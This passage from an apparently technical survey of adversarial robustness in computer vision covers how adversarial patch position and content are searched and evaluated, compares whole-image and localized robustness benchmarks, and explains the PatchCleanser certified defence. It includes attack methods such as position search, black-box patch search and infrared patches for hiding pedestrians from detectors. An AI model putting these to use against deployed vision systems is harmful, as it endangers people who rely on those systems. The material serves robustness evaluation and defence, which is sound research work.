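where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patch fools one image at 90% of positions and another at 1%. Both images count when q = 0, but only the first counts when q = 0.5. ASR₀ is therefore the success rate at the best position, and the area under the whole curve from q = 0 to q = 1 is the success rate at a random one. An attacker who controls the exact position cares about the curve near zero. One who sticks a patch on a moving object cares more about the other end. For the 50-pixel patches, Guitar leads up to about q = 0.4 and Plate leads beyond it, which explains why their order in the table reverses.

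### Checks on the PatchMap figures

The preprint describes a sweep over 50,000 images and ten patches. In the journal version, published in December 2025, Kimhi and colleagues add a table that lists 2,000 images and two patches, but the older numbers remain elsewhere in the text. The smaller numbers must be right, because with three sizes and a grid of 112 by 112 positions they give 150,528,000 runs of the model, which matches the stated total of 1.5 × 10⁸. The larger numbers would give nearly 19 billion.

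Both versions also give a figure of 1.1 × 10⁸ runs after leaving out positions where the patch would stick out of the image. That roughly fits the smaller design as well. On a grid of every second pixel, a 50-pixel square has 7,744 positions fully inside the image, a 25-pixel square has 10,000 and a 10-pixel square has 11,664, which makes about 1.18 × 10⁸ runs for two patches and 2,000 images. But the formula for ASR_q divides by all 12,544 grid points at every size. If the sweep skipped positions where the patch sticks out, a 50-pixel patch could never reach a share above 62%, and its curve would have to be zero beyond that point.

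The figures for the best position are open to more serious doubt. The journal version describes a pilot study on 50 images, which Kimhi and colleagues used to pick the two most successful of the ten patches. In the pilot, 84% of images had at least one position where the Plate patch fooled the model, and 94% had one for Guitar. They report exactly the same figures for the full set. This may be a coincidence, or the main table may repeat the pilot's results. If it does, the 84% comes from at most 50 images, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 71% to 92%. Even the lower end is far above the 39% for random placement, so the main finding would still hold.

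Kimhi and colleagues also used the pilot to justify testing only every second pixel, since this gave nearly the same results as testing every pixel. They attribute the agreement to the first layer of ResNet-50, which moves its filters two pixels at a time, but this doesn't explain it, because shifting a patch by one pixel changes how it lines up with the filters. The measured agreement is better evidence for skipping pixels. Testing the skipped positions could raise the success rate at the best position but not lower it.

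A 10-pixel square covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, not "barely 2%" as the text says. The error makes the result look weaker than it is, since even at this size some position changed the label on 69% of images with Plate and 71% with Guitar.

These results don't show how many of the failures come from the pattern on the patch. Any opaque square can make a classifier fail if it hides the dog's head, and Kimhi and colleagues report no test with a plain grey square. In the pilot, all ten patches had a position that worked on between 76% and 94% of images. Rates this similar could mean that most failures came from hiding parts of the object, or that all ten patterns were effective. Testing a 50-pixel grey square would take about 15 million more runs, a tenth of the number in the sweep. The published data include the predicted labels, so they could already give a partial answer.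 Hiding half of a dog is unlikely to make a classifier label it a plate, so the share of errors with the patch's target label would show how often the pattern caused the error.

The comparison also covers only image classification with one set of unrotated patterns. Kimhi and colleagues point out that extending it to detection or segmentation is harder, because those tasks involve images with many objects and use different scoring.

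### Optimizing position and content together

The best position for one pattern may be poor for another. An attacker who fixes either the pattern or the position and searches over the other can miss the most damaging combination. Alternating between the two searches can still miss it. Suppose there are two positions and two patterns, and the table shows the model's loss for each combination.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
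|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Position 2 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose a patch with pattern A at position 1 gives a loss of 5. Moving the patch lowers the loss to 4, and changing the pattern instead lowers it to 3. A search that makes one change at a time and accepts only changes that raise the loss will stop at 5, and never find the loss of 9 that comes from making both changes together.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, searched over the patch's position. After each gradient step on the colours, their attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. It keeps the move that raises the loss the most, or leaves the patch in place if none does. Many restarts from random positions reduce the risk of getting stuck. Rao et al. tested small networks on 32 by 32 pixel images with an 8 by 8 patch, which they kept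 out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it would not hide the object.

The next table shows their results on German traffic signs. Each figure is the share of images that the model got wrong under the most damaging of 33 restarts, including the 2% to 3% that it got wrong without a patch. Every restart in the first column put the patch in the same place near the top left corner, while each restart in the other two columns began at a random position.

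| Training | One fixed position | Random positions | Random positions, then moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| With patches at the fixed position | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| With patches at random positions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| With patches that move | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

The attack optimized the colours in every case, so the jump from 12.5% to 95.4% is due to position. The model in the second row was trained with patches in one place. It would seem almost perfectly robust if tested with patches there, but it fails on more than nine images in ten when the patch can go elsewhere. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary model failed on at least 99.9% of images wherever the patch was, so position made no visible difference.

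Moving the patch adds much less damage than trying many starting positions. It also needs five forward passes per step instead of one, and using the same computation for more random starts might have produced some of the extra damage. For images this small, a tester could try every position. An 8 by 8 patch has 336 positions outside the centre, so 100 gradient steps at each would take 33,600 steps per image, compared with 6,000 for the 33 restarts.

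One result from Rao and colleagues shows how a search can fail even on small images. Against the ordinary traffic sign model, the error rate dropped slightly when they enlarged the patch from 8 by 8 to 11 by 11 pixels. They suggest that a larger patch has less room to move. But the border where they allowed patches is 11 pixels wide, so every permitted 8 by 8 square lies inside a permitted 11 by 11 one. The drop must therefore come from the search, not from greater resistance to larger patches.

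Running the attack for more steps greatly increased the error of models trained on patches. On CIFAR10, with three restarts at random positions, the error of one such model was 16.4% after 10 steps, 18.1% after 100 and 57.2% after 1,000. Rao and colleagues also mapped where patches ended up after 1,000 short restarts. A patch in nearly any position could fool the ordinary model, but only a few positions worked against the models trained on patches. Testing only a handful of positions is therefore most misleading for models that have some real robustness.

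*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The search starts with a random pattern at a random position. Each step changes either the position or part of the pattern, and the change is kept if it brings the model closer to an error. The changes are large at first and become smaller, so the search explores widely before refining what it has found.

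With 10,000 queries per image, a black-box patch attack fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images and VGG, an older convolutional network, on 87.8%. The patch was 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture, and had 42,025 possible positions, so the attack could not have tried them all. The gradient-based attack of Rao and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on 82.2% of images and VGG on 98.3%, so the black-box figure for VGG understates the possible damage by at least ten points.

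Croce and colleagues also varied how the attack divides its queries. Results were best or nearly best when it changed the pattern four times for every change of position. Changing the position nine times for every change of pattern lowered the success rate from 79.5% to 72.0% on ResNet-50 and from 87.8% to 76.8% on VGG. Finding a good pattern seems to need more queries than finding a good position, at least for patches of this size. Croce and colleagues did not test the attack with a fixed position, so we can't say how much the position search adds.

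These results are somewhat hard to reconcile with PatchMap's. A 20-pixel patch optimized for each image fooled ResNet-50 on about 80% of images. In PatchMap, a ready-made 10-pixel patch, with a quarter of the area, fooled it on about 70% when only the position was chosen. The results come from different images and don't contradict each other, but either the optimized attacks miss much of the possible damage or PatchMap's figure for 10-pixel patches is too high. Running both attacks on the same images would show which.

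### Irregular, multiple and faint patches

Newer attacks also search over the shape and number of patches. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *IMPACT* that earlier methods lost effectiveness by treating shape, position, number and content separately. Their method describes the whole arrangement with a much smaller set of numbers, then searches in two phases without gradients. The first phase chooses the mask and content together using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, forms new ones from the differences between existing ones, and retains those that do better. The second phase keeps the mask fixed and refines the colours with a similar method. A separate step merges scattered regions into connected, irregular patches that someone could make.

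Yang and colleagues report that this two-phase attack significantly outperforms several leading attacks. The first phase addresses the problem in the two-by-two example, since a population can hold pattern B at position 2 even if most candidates are near position 1. But the second phase cannot repair a bad mask, and the compact description leaves out some possible patches. The result is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, though probably a tighter one.

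Small tests on object detectors support the idea that shape and position matter together. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), a paper on hiding pedestrians from infrared cameras, the attack succeeded 93.60% of the time when both shape and position were optimized and never when neither was. The tests that varied only one of the two averaged over just five random shapes or positions. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports that success rose from 73.33% to 83.33% when the search covered position as well as shape. But the damage to the detector's average precision on ordinary camera images fell slightly, from 99.19% to 94.31%.

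An irregular outline doesn't in itself make a patch more effective. In *BadPatch* (2024), when patches were filled with random noise, squares were more effective than irregular shapes of the same size. Irregular shapes help only if the search finds good ones, which is harder because there are more shapes to choose from.

The hard-to-see patches of Dutta and Zhang take position into account in a different way. Their attack chooses the position once, before it optimizes any colours. For every possible window it adds up, pixel by pixel,

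J / Sens

where J estimates how much the classifier relies on that part of the image for the correct label, and Sens how easily a person would notice a change there. Sens is low where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot, as in grass or fur. The window with the highest total is therefore one that matters to the model and can also hide large changes.

On ResNet-50, an 84 by 84 patch placed in this way produced the chosen label "toaster" on 99.5% of images. In a study, 28 viewers picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time. But the patch covers 14% of the image, and position can hardly affect the success rate at this size, since two older methods with plainly visible patches reached at least 99.1% on the same network. On a Swin transformer, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% with a patch covering 14% of the image to 72.2% with one covering 2%. Some of the attacks that failed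 at 2% might well succeed with the patch in another position, because the method chooses the position partly for concealment and never changes it.

### What a few trial positions can miss

Attacks from 2026 still try only a small fraction of the possible positions. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a joint search over position, texture and size, but restricts positions to a coarse grid. *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks models that describe infrared images, tries five random positions with ten gradient steps at each. If none succeeds, it continues from the most promising one for up to 290 more steps. This limits the attack to 340 steps per image, but a position that would need 50 steps to look promising is dropped after ten.

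*InfraQR* (2026) instead moves a plain grey square around the edge of the image and keeps the position where it does the most harm. All the attacks in its comparison then use that position, so differences between them come from the patches and how they were optimized. This is sensible for comparing patches but less suited to finding the worst case, since an optimized pattern may have the most influence somewhere other than where a grey square hides the most useful information.

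The measure behind ASR_q shows how much a small sample can miss. If a patch works at a share r of all positions, the chance that at least one of k random positions works is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If an image is vulnerable at half of all positions, five trials find a vulnerable position 97% of the time. If only 1% of positions are vulnerable, the chance is 5% with five trials and 28% with 33, and a tester needs 299 trials to reach 95%. This calculation assumes that the attack always succeeds at a vulnerable position, so real searches need more trials.

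For segmentation, a full search over a large street scene is impractical, but a tester could run a coarse one. A 100-pixel square has 200 non-overlapping positions in a full-size Cityscapes image, so 150 gradient steps at each position would take 30,000 steps. A tester could do this for a sample of images and then search more finely around the worst positions. The results should be kept separate for each position, not combined into a per-pixel union. The relative corruption error would suit this test because the scored area changes as the square moves. The test could miss a vulnerable spot between grid points, but it would reveal far more about the effect of position than testing one square at the centre and another in a corner.

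## The same models under whole-image and localized tests

Most published robustness scores come from tests in which every pixel may change. These tests need no search over positions, and they already cover well over a hundred models. Their rankings sometimes also hold for localized attacks, but in several direct comparisons, the model that did better in one kind of test did worse in the other.

### What the whole-image benchmarks measure

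AutoAttack is the standard test of robustness to small changes to every pixel. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image.

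The two PGD versions adjust their step size automatically. The step starts at 2ε and can be halved only at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 rounds are rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the rounds since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the attack returns to the best image found so far.

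One of the two versions also replaces cross-entropy, which can fail for a trivial reason. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the raw scores 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its scores by 100 never changes a label. But the top two scores are now 200 apart, so the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust when it isn't. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

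DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, DLR is −2/5 both before and after the multiplication. DLR becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 models trained to resist whole-image changes. The most effective fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. The new step rule lowered this to 54.00%, and using the DLR loss as well lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 models. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on worst-case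 accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defended models on it, each listed with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack. According to *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the leaderboards cover two ways of limiting a perturbation. One limits the largest change to any pixel value, as ε does. The other limits the ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

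*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests models on ordinary damage by adding noise, blur, weather effects and similar defects to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Nobody searches for the noise pattern that harms a particular model most, so the score measures performance under typical conditions, not the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that one adversarial defence still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it, so a model can withstand ordinary damage to the whole image and still be vulnerable to whole-image attacks.

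### Which perturbations a whole-image result covers

Because every localized perturbation is also a whole-image perturbation with the same ε, a classifier's scores on a fixed set of images satisfy

robust accuracy, whole image ≤ robust accuracy, inside M

A certificate for whole-image changes up to ε also covers changes confined to a mask of any shape or position, as long as the localized attacker is limited to the same ε.

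A model's true robust accuracy may be lower than its AutoAttack score, so the score doesn't guarantee the same accuracy under a localized attack with the same perturbation limit. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 55% under an attack confined to one corner, also at 8/255. The whole-image test allows those corner perturbations too, so AutoAttack missed some successful perturbations, and whole-image robust accuracy is at most 55%.

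However, whole-image and localized tests often use different perturbation budgets. Whole-image tests commonly use 4/255 or 8/255, while Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues used 16/255 and 32/255 inside their square. Even a proof of robustness at 8/255 would not cover those attacks.

Adversarial patches lie outside the whole-image set altogether, and their ℓ2 lengths show how far outside they can be. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one of them by 4/255 gives a length of

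(4/255) · √150,528 ≈ 6.1

A 50-pixel square patch covers 5% of the image, or 7,500 values, but each value can change by as much as 1. The length of the perturbation can therefore reach √7,500 ≈ 86.6, about 14 times the whole-image limit of 6.1. For a patch that covers a share r of the image, the ratio of its length to that limit is at most √r/ε, whatever the image's resolution. Within a length of 6.1, an attacker could change only 37 values by their full range, or about 12 pixels.

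A real patch seldom gets near 86.6, because every value under it would have to go from one extreme to the other. On a mid-grey background, the limit is half that. Length is also a poor measure of harm, because many tiny changes spread over an object may do more damage than a large change in an empty corner. Neither set contains the other, because the patch attacker cannot touch the rest of the image and the whole-image attacker cannot make large changes anywhere. A model could therefore do well against one attacker and badly against the other, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

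### Whole-image training against patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used whole-image and localized attacks to test models trained in different ways. The models recognised either the faces of ten people in 224 by 224 pixel photographs or 16 kinds of US traffic sign in 32 by 32 pixel images. For whole-image training, they began with a small ε and doubled it until it reached 16/255. For localized training, they found where a grey rectangle did the most harm and then ran PGD inside it. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models.

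| Training | Faces, whole image at 8/255 | Faces, patch over 5% | Signs, whole image at 8/255 | Signs, patch over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.69% | 24.65% | 75.87% |
| Whole-image | 73.62% | 48.26% | 86.76% | 86.93% |
| Rectangles | 0% | 98.72% | 46.86% | 90.33% |

Whole-image training made the face model much more robust to the attack it had trained on but much less robust to the patch. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower (94.15% instead of 99.30%), but that explains little of the 32-point drop in accuracy under the patch attack. For traffic signs, the same kind of training helped against both attacks.

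The effect also depends on the size of the patch. When the patch covered 15% of a face image, the model with whole-image training kept 28.85% accuracy and the ordinary one 19.41%, so the order reversed again. A tester who tried only one size could conclude that whole-image training helps or that it hurts, depending on the size chosen.

Wu and colleagues consider whether whole-image training protects so poorly against localized attacks because whole-image attacks are too hard to learn from or because they differ too much from localized ones. They favour the second reason because the trained models did become robust to whole-image attacks. This fits the face recognition results, but it doesn't explain why the traffic sign model gained robustness to patches as well. The relative length √r/ε is the same in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. The tasks differ in their networks, image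 sizes and classes, but the study did not vary these separately.

Training with rectangles transferred just as unevenly to whole-image attacks. On traffic signs, it raised accuracy at 8/255 by 22 points. Wu and colleagues call it largely unhelpful against these attacks, but that is right only for faces.

The patch in these tests was fairly weak. Wu and colleagues designed it using 27 face images or 15 traffic signs, then placed it at random on the test images. A patch made for each image would probably do more harm, and their other tests used attacks made that way. After 1,000 rounds of a sticker attack on stop signs, the ordinary model still recognised 25% of the signs, the model with whole-image training 42.5%, and the model trained on rectangles 90.5%. The models ranked in the same order as they did against the patch on traffic signs, but this test had only 40 stop signs, so each one counts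 for 2.5 percentage points.

### Ready-made patches on many models

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *ImageNet-Patch*, the source of PatchMap's patches. They optimized each of the ten patches to fool three older networks at once. They then tested 127 models on the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, adding each patch with a random shift and a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees. The table shows seven of the 15 models they report in detail. They used none of the seven to design the patches.

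| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a patch | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 33% |
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 27% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 41% |
| ResNet-50, version 1 | Whole-image adversarial | 62.5% | 49.5% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | Whole-image adversarial | 64.1% | 48.6% | 24% |
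| ResNet-50, version 3 | Whole-image adversarial | 53.5% | 38.5% | 28% |
| Best of three large-data models | Far more images | 83.8% | 77.4% | 8% |

In these figures, the drop is 13 to 16 points for the adversarially trained models and 20 to 28 for the ordinary ones, though Pintor and colleagues describe the two as similar. The patches produced their target label at most 0.5% of the time on the adversarially trained models, compared with up to 10.6% on the ordinary ones. Across all 127 models, those with adversarial training kept more accuracy against the patches than their clean accuracy would predict, but this advantage was much weaker than against the whole-image changes they had trained on.

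The large-data model did best, although it had no adversarial training. Ordinary training usually leaves a model with almost no accuracy under a whole-image attack, so a ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack would very likely put this model below all three versions of ResNet-50.

Part of the adversarially trained models' advantage may come from how the patches were made. Pintor and colleagues designed them on networks with ordinary training, and a patch made for one model can be almost harmless to another. They note that attacking each model directly would give a more accurate result. A patch optimized against an adversarially trained model might lower its accuracy much further. If so, the near-zero success rate would reflect poor transfer more than real resistance.

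*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, the study behind PatchMap, used some of these patches to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The rates below are the share of correctly classified images that each model misclassified once the patch was added. The guided positions come from a segmentation model that finds the main object.

| Patch | Position | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
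|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | Random | 39% | 36% |
| Plate, 50 pixels | Guided | 46% | 39% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | Random | 19% | 11% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | Guided | 21% | 14% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | Random | 32% | 24% |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | Random | 19% | 9% |

Whole-image training lowered the success rate in every row, but by only three points for the large Plate patch in a random position. It helped more against the small patches, roughly halving the success rate of the small Guitar patch. One possible reason is that a large patch hides too much of the object for any training to make up for.

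These rates leave out the images that a model gets wrong without a patch. The adversarially trained model appears to be version 3 in the earlier table, which is right on about 54% of clean images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With a large Plate patch in a random position, the ordinary model would then still label about 46% of all images correctly and the adversarially trained one about 34%. The ordinary model therefore looks better to someone who needs correct labels, even though the patch changes a smaller share of the adversarially trained model's correct labels. The rates also cover different images for each model, and those that the adversarially trained model gets right may be easier on average, which would make its rate look better.

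None of these figures is a worst case over patch positions. Kimhi and colleagues ran the full position search only on the ordinary model. In earlier tests by Rao and colleagues, attacks on models trained on patches succeeded at only a few positions, which random placement mostly misses. If the same holds after whole-image training, the real difference between the two models could be smaller than it appears in the table.

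### Training against both threats

If whole-image training and patch training each leave gaps, one remedy is to combine them, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did for object detectors in *PBCAT*. During training, they changed every pixel by up to 4/255 and added a stronger localized perturbation to about half of the objects. For the localized perturbation, they placed a square at random within the object's bounding box, divided it into 64 smaller squares and perturbed only the 32 with the largest gradients. They limited these changes to 64/255, or 32/255 for some detectors, so the changes are localized perturbations by the definition used here, not adversarial patches.

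The tests used three attacks designed to hide people from a detector. AdvPatch is a patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. The scores are average precision, where a detection counts as correct if its box and the true box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
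| Faster R-CNN | Whole-image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Both | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Whole-image | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | Both | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Whole-image | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | Both | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Whole-image training alone made Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, more robust to the patch, but it lowered FCOS's score by 24 points. Against the clothing patterns, it helped FCOS but not DN-DETR. Li and colleagues highlight the gains for Faster R-CNN, their main detector, and conclude that whole-image training also improves robustness to physical attacks, but the results for FCOS and DN-DETR show that this doesn't hold in general.

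Combined training gave the best score in all nine comparisons, although it improved FCOS by only four points against the patch. It lowered Faster R-CNN's score on ordinary photographs of people by less than one point. Defences that need no adversarial training remain competitive against patches. One of them, Jedi, tries to find and remove the patch before detection. It scored 64.4 on AdvPatch, higher than whole-image training, but only 2.3 and 0.7 on the clothing patterns.

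Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN with only the localized part, using plain squares. It scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than with ordinary training. Adding the faint whole-image changes raised this to 72.8, and choosing the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. The low score from squares alone is surprising because the face model of Wu and colleagues reached 98.72% after training with only rectangles. Localized training may have worked much better for the face model because Wu and colleagues chose harmful positions and allowed larger changes, while the detectors trained on weaker changes in random positions. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same task.

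### Noise and attacks in part of a street scene

Different localized tests can also give conflicting results. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested models on street scenes with ImageNet-C corruptions in parts of the image, then attacked the same models. For the corruption test, they divided each image into 256×256-pixel tiles, gave each tile a 50% chance of corruption, and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the corrupted tiles. The table shows the results at the highest severity.

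| Model | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 82.3% | 22.4% | 70.7% | 19.8% | 68.2% |
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 11.6% | 60.4% |

With noise in about half of the image, SegFormer-B1 lost only three points in the clean half, while DeepLabV3-ResNet lost more than 22. SegFormer-B1 was also far better than DeepLabV3-ResNet inside noisy tiles but slightly worse inside snowy ones, so its advantage inside corrupted tiles depends on the type of corruption. Outside the corrupted tiles, SegFormer-B1 had the highest accuracy of all 14 models for noise, snow and brightness at this severity.

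The order reversed in the region-aware attack tests, where the SegFormer models lost much more accuracy than DeepLabV3-ResNet, even when the attacker controlled only a 100-pixel square. Noise over half of the image barely affected SegFormer's predictions elsewhere, but faint adversarial changes to one small square did severe damage. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to attention.

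The two tests are harder to compare because they use different scores. The noise test measures accuracy on single corrupted images, while the attack test reports the per-pixel union over three attacks, which exaggerates the damage to any one image. The difference in scoring can't explain the whole reversal, because a single attack through a 200-pixel square already removed about 60% of the SegFormer models' accuracy.

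PSPNet did badly outside the noisy tiles and also lost a lot of accuracy to the larger attacked square, so the reversal is not a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. A model's sensitivity to noise is therefore no evidence that it resists attacks.

### Combining a noise-resistant and an attack-resistant model

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues then asked whether two models with opposite strengths could cover for each other. They paired SegFormer with a more attack-resistant model, such as DeepLabV3, and averaged the class probabilities at every pixel:

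g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

Here f₁ is the attack-resistant model, f₂ is SegFormer, and γ lies between 0 and 1. They attacked the combined model directly. This was essential because an attack made for SegFormer alone would have barely affected the attack-resistant model. For Gaussian noise, they compared the combined model with SegFormer inside the noisy tiles. For attacks, they compared it with the attack-resistant model outside the attacked square, using the union of five attacks.

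They report that γ = 0.4 kept most of the resistance to attack while greatly reducing the errors under noise, especially in combinations with DeepLabV3. On clean images, some combinations were also more accurate than either model alone.

But the formula and the discussion use γ inconsistently. In the formula, γ is the weight given to DeepLabV3, the attack-resistant model. In the discussion, raising γ makes the combination better against noise and worse against attacks, as if γ were SegFormer's weight. A γ of 0.4 would therefore give DeepLabV3 a weight of 40% by the formula and 60% by the discussion.

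A small calculation makes the second reading more plausible. Suppose an attack makes SegFormer give the correct class a probability of 0.05 and a wrong class 0.95, while DeepLabV3 still gives them 0.90 and 0.10. If DeepLabV3 has a weight of 40%, the averages are 0.39 and 0.61, so the combination predicts the wrong class. At 60%, they are 0.56 and 0.44, and it predicts the correct one. A combination that keeps most of its resistance to attack is therefore more likely to be the one that gives DeepLabV3 the larger weight. This isn't conclusive, since SegFormer may be less confident in its errors than in the example.

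Anyone who wants to reuse the result should test both weightings. They should also attack the combination with more rounds and other losses, because a search that has to fool two models at once may simply fail more often. The combined model also has to run both networks on every image, which is a real drawback in a car, where the models were chosen partly for speed.

### Averages over many kinds of attack

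No single test predicts the others, so a benchmark could run many and report both the average and the worst result. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including small pixel changes, shifts in colour and slight spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, the researchers express a model's accuracy on each attack as a percentage of the best accuracy reached by a model trained for that attack, which they call the competitiveness ratio.

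Suppose the best models keep 60%, 50% and 40% accuracy against three attacks, and a model with a new defence keeps 54%, 40% and 4%. Divided by the best models' accuracy, its scores are 90%, 80% and 10%. The average of 60% looks respectable, but the lowest score shows that the third attack defeats the model almost completely.

Dai and colleagues found this pattern throughout their benchmark. Defences had improved on average, but every one of the 16 models did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Adversarial patches are not among the attack types they list. Adding them could raise or lower a model's average, but could not raise its worst ratio. They do mention patches when they define the case in which a defender has prepared for none of the attacks that occur. Their example is a defender who trains against imperceptible changes and then faces a patch.

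More recently, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading RobustBench models, across several ways of measuring a perturbation's size and across spatial and semantic changes. The result is in the same direction as the earlier benchmark's, but it comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

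Adding localized attacks to the existing rankings would require few new tools. ImageNet-Patch already uses RobustBench's 5,000 images, and its ten patches need only 50,000 runs per model. AutoAttack's versions of PGD can run inside a mask, since they only need a way to return the image to the permitted set after each step. At the same ε, every image that a masked attack breaks but AutoAttack did not would lower the upper bound for both tests. For patches, the tester would drop the ε limit and optimize a new patch against each model, which takes more computation but does not depend on a patch transferring from another network.

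## Guarantees that cover every patch of a given size

A 32-pixel square patch fits into a 224-by-224-pixel image in 37,249 positions, and each of its 3,072 colour values can take 256 levels, so no search can try every patch. A certificate avoids the search by making the patch's content irrelevant. If the defender blanks out an area that contains the whole patch, the rest of the image is the same as it would be without an attack, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

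### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, solves this with a set of masks that together cover every possible patch position. The defender's masks are opaque squares that blank out part of the image and are separate from the attacker's perturbation mask M.

Consider one side of the image. Suppose each mask is m pixels wide and starts s pixels after the previous one. Counting pixels from 0, a patch of width p that sticks out beyond the first mask must start at pixel m − p + 1 or later. If

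m = p + s − 1

then that is pixel s, where the next mask begins, so the next mask can take over. For a 32-pixel patch and six masks along each side, s is 33 and m is 64. In two dimensions this makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image, and at least one of them hides any given patch completely.

The defence then works with any image classifier, as follows.

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and record the classifier's label.
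2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label. For every mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one.
4. If all the labels with two masks agree for one of these first masks, return that label.
5. If no first mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

To certify an image, a tester checks that the classifier gives the clean version its known, correct label under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. If this two-mask condition holds, the defence gives the correct label whatever patch of the given size the attacker adds.

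To see why, let H be a mask that hides the patch completely. Whenever H is in place, the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as it would from the clean image with the same masks, so its label is correct. This rules out a wrong answer at each step where the defence can stop:

- At step 2, one of the 36 labels comes from H and is correct. If they all agree, they are all correct.
- At step 4, a first mask with a wrong label also gets H as a second mask. That pair gives the correct label, so the labels disagree and the wrong one fails the test.
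- At step 5, a wrong majority would mean that H gave a minority label in step 1. But every pair that includes H gives the correct label, so the defence would already have returned it at step 4.

The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker designed the patch or what the attacker knows, so it also holds against someone who has studied the defence in detail.

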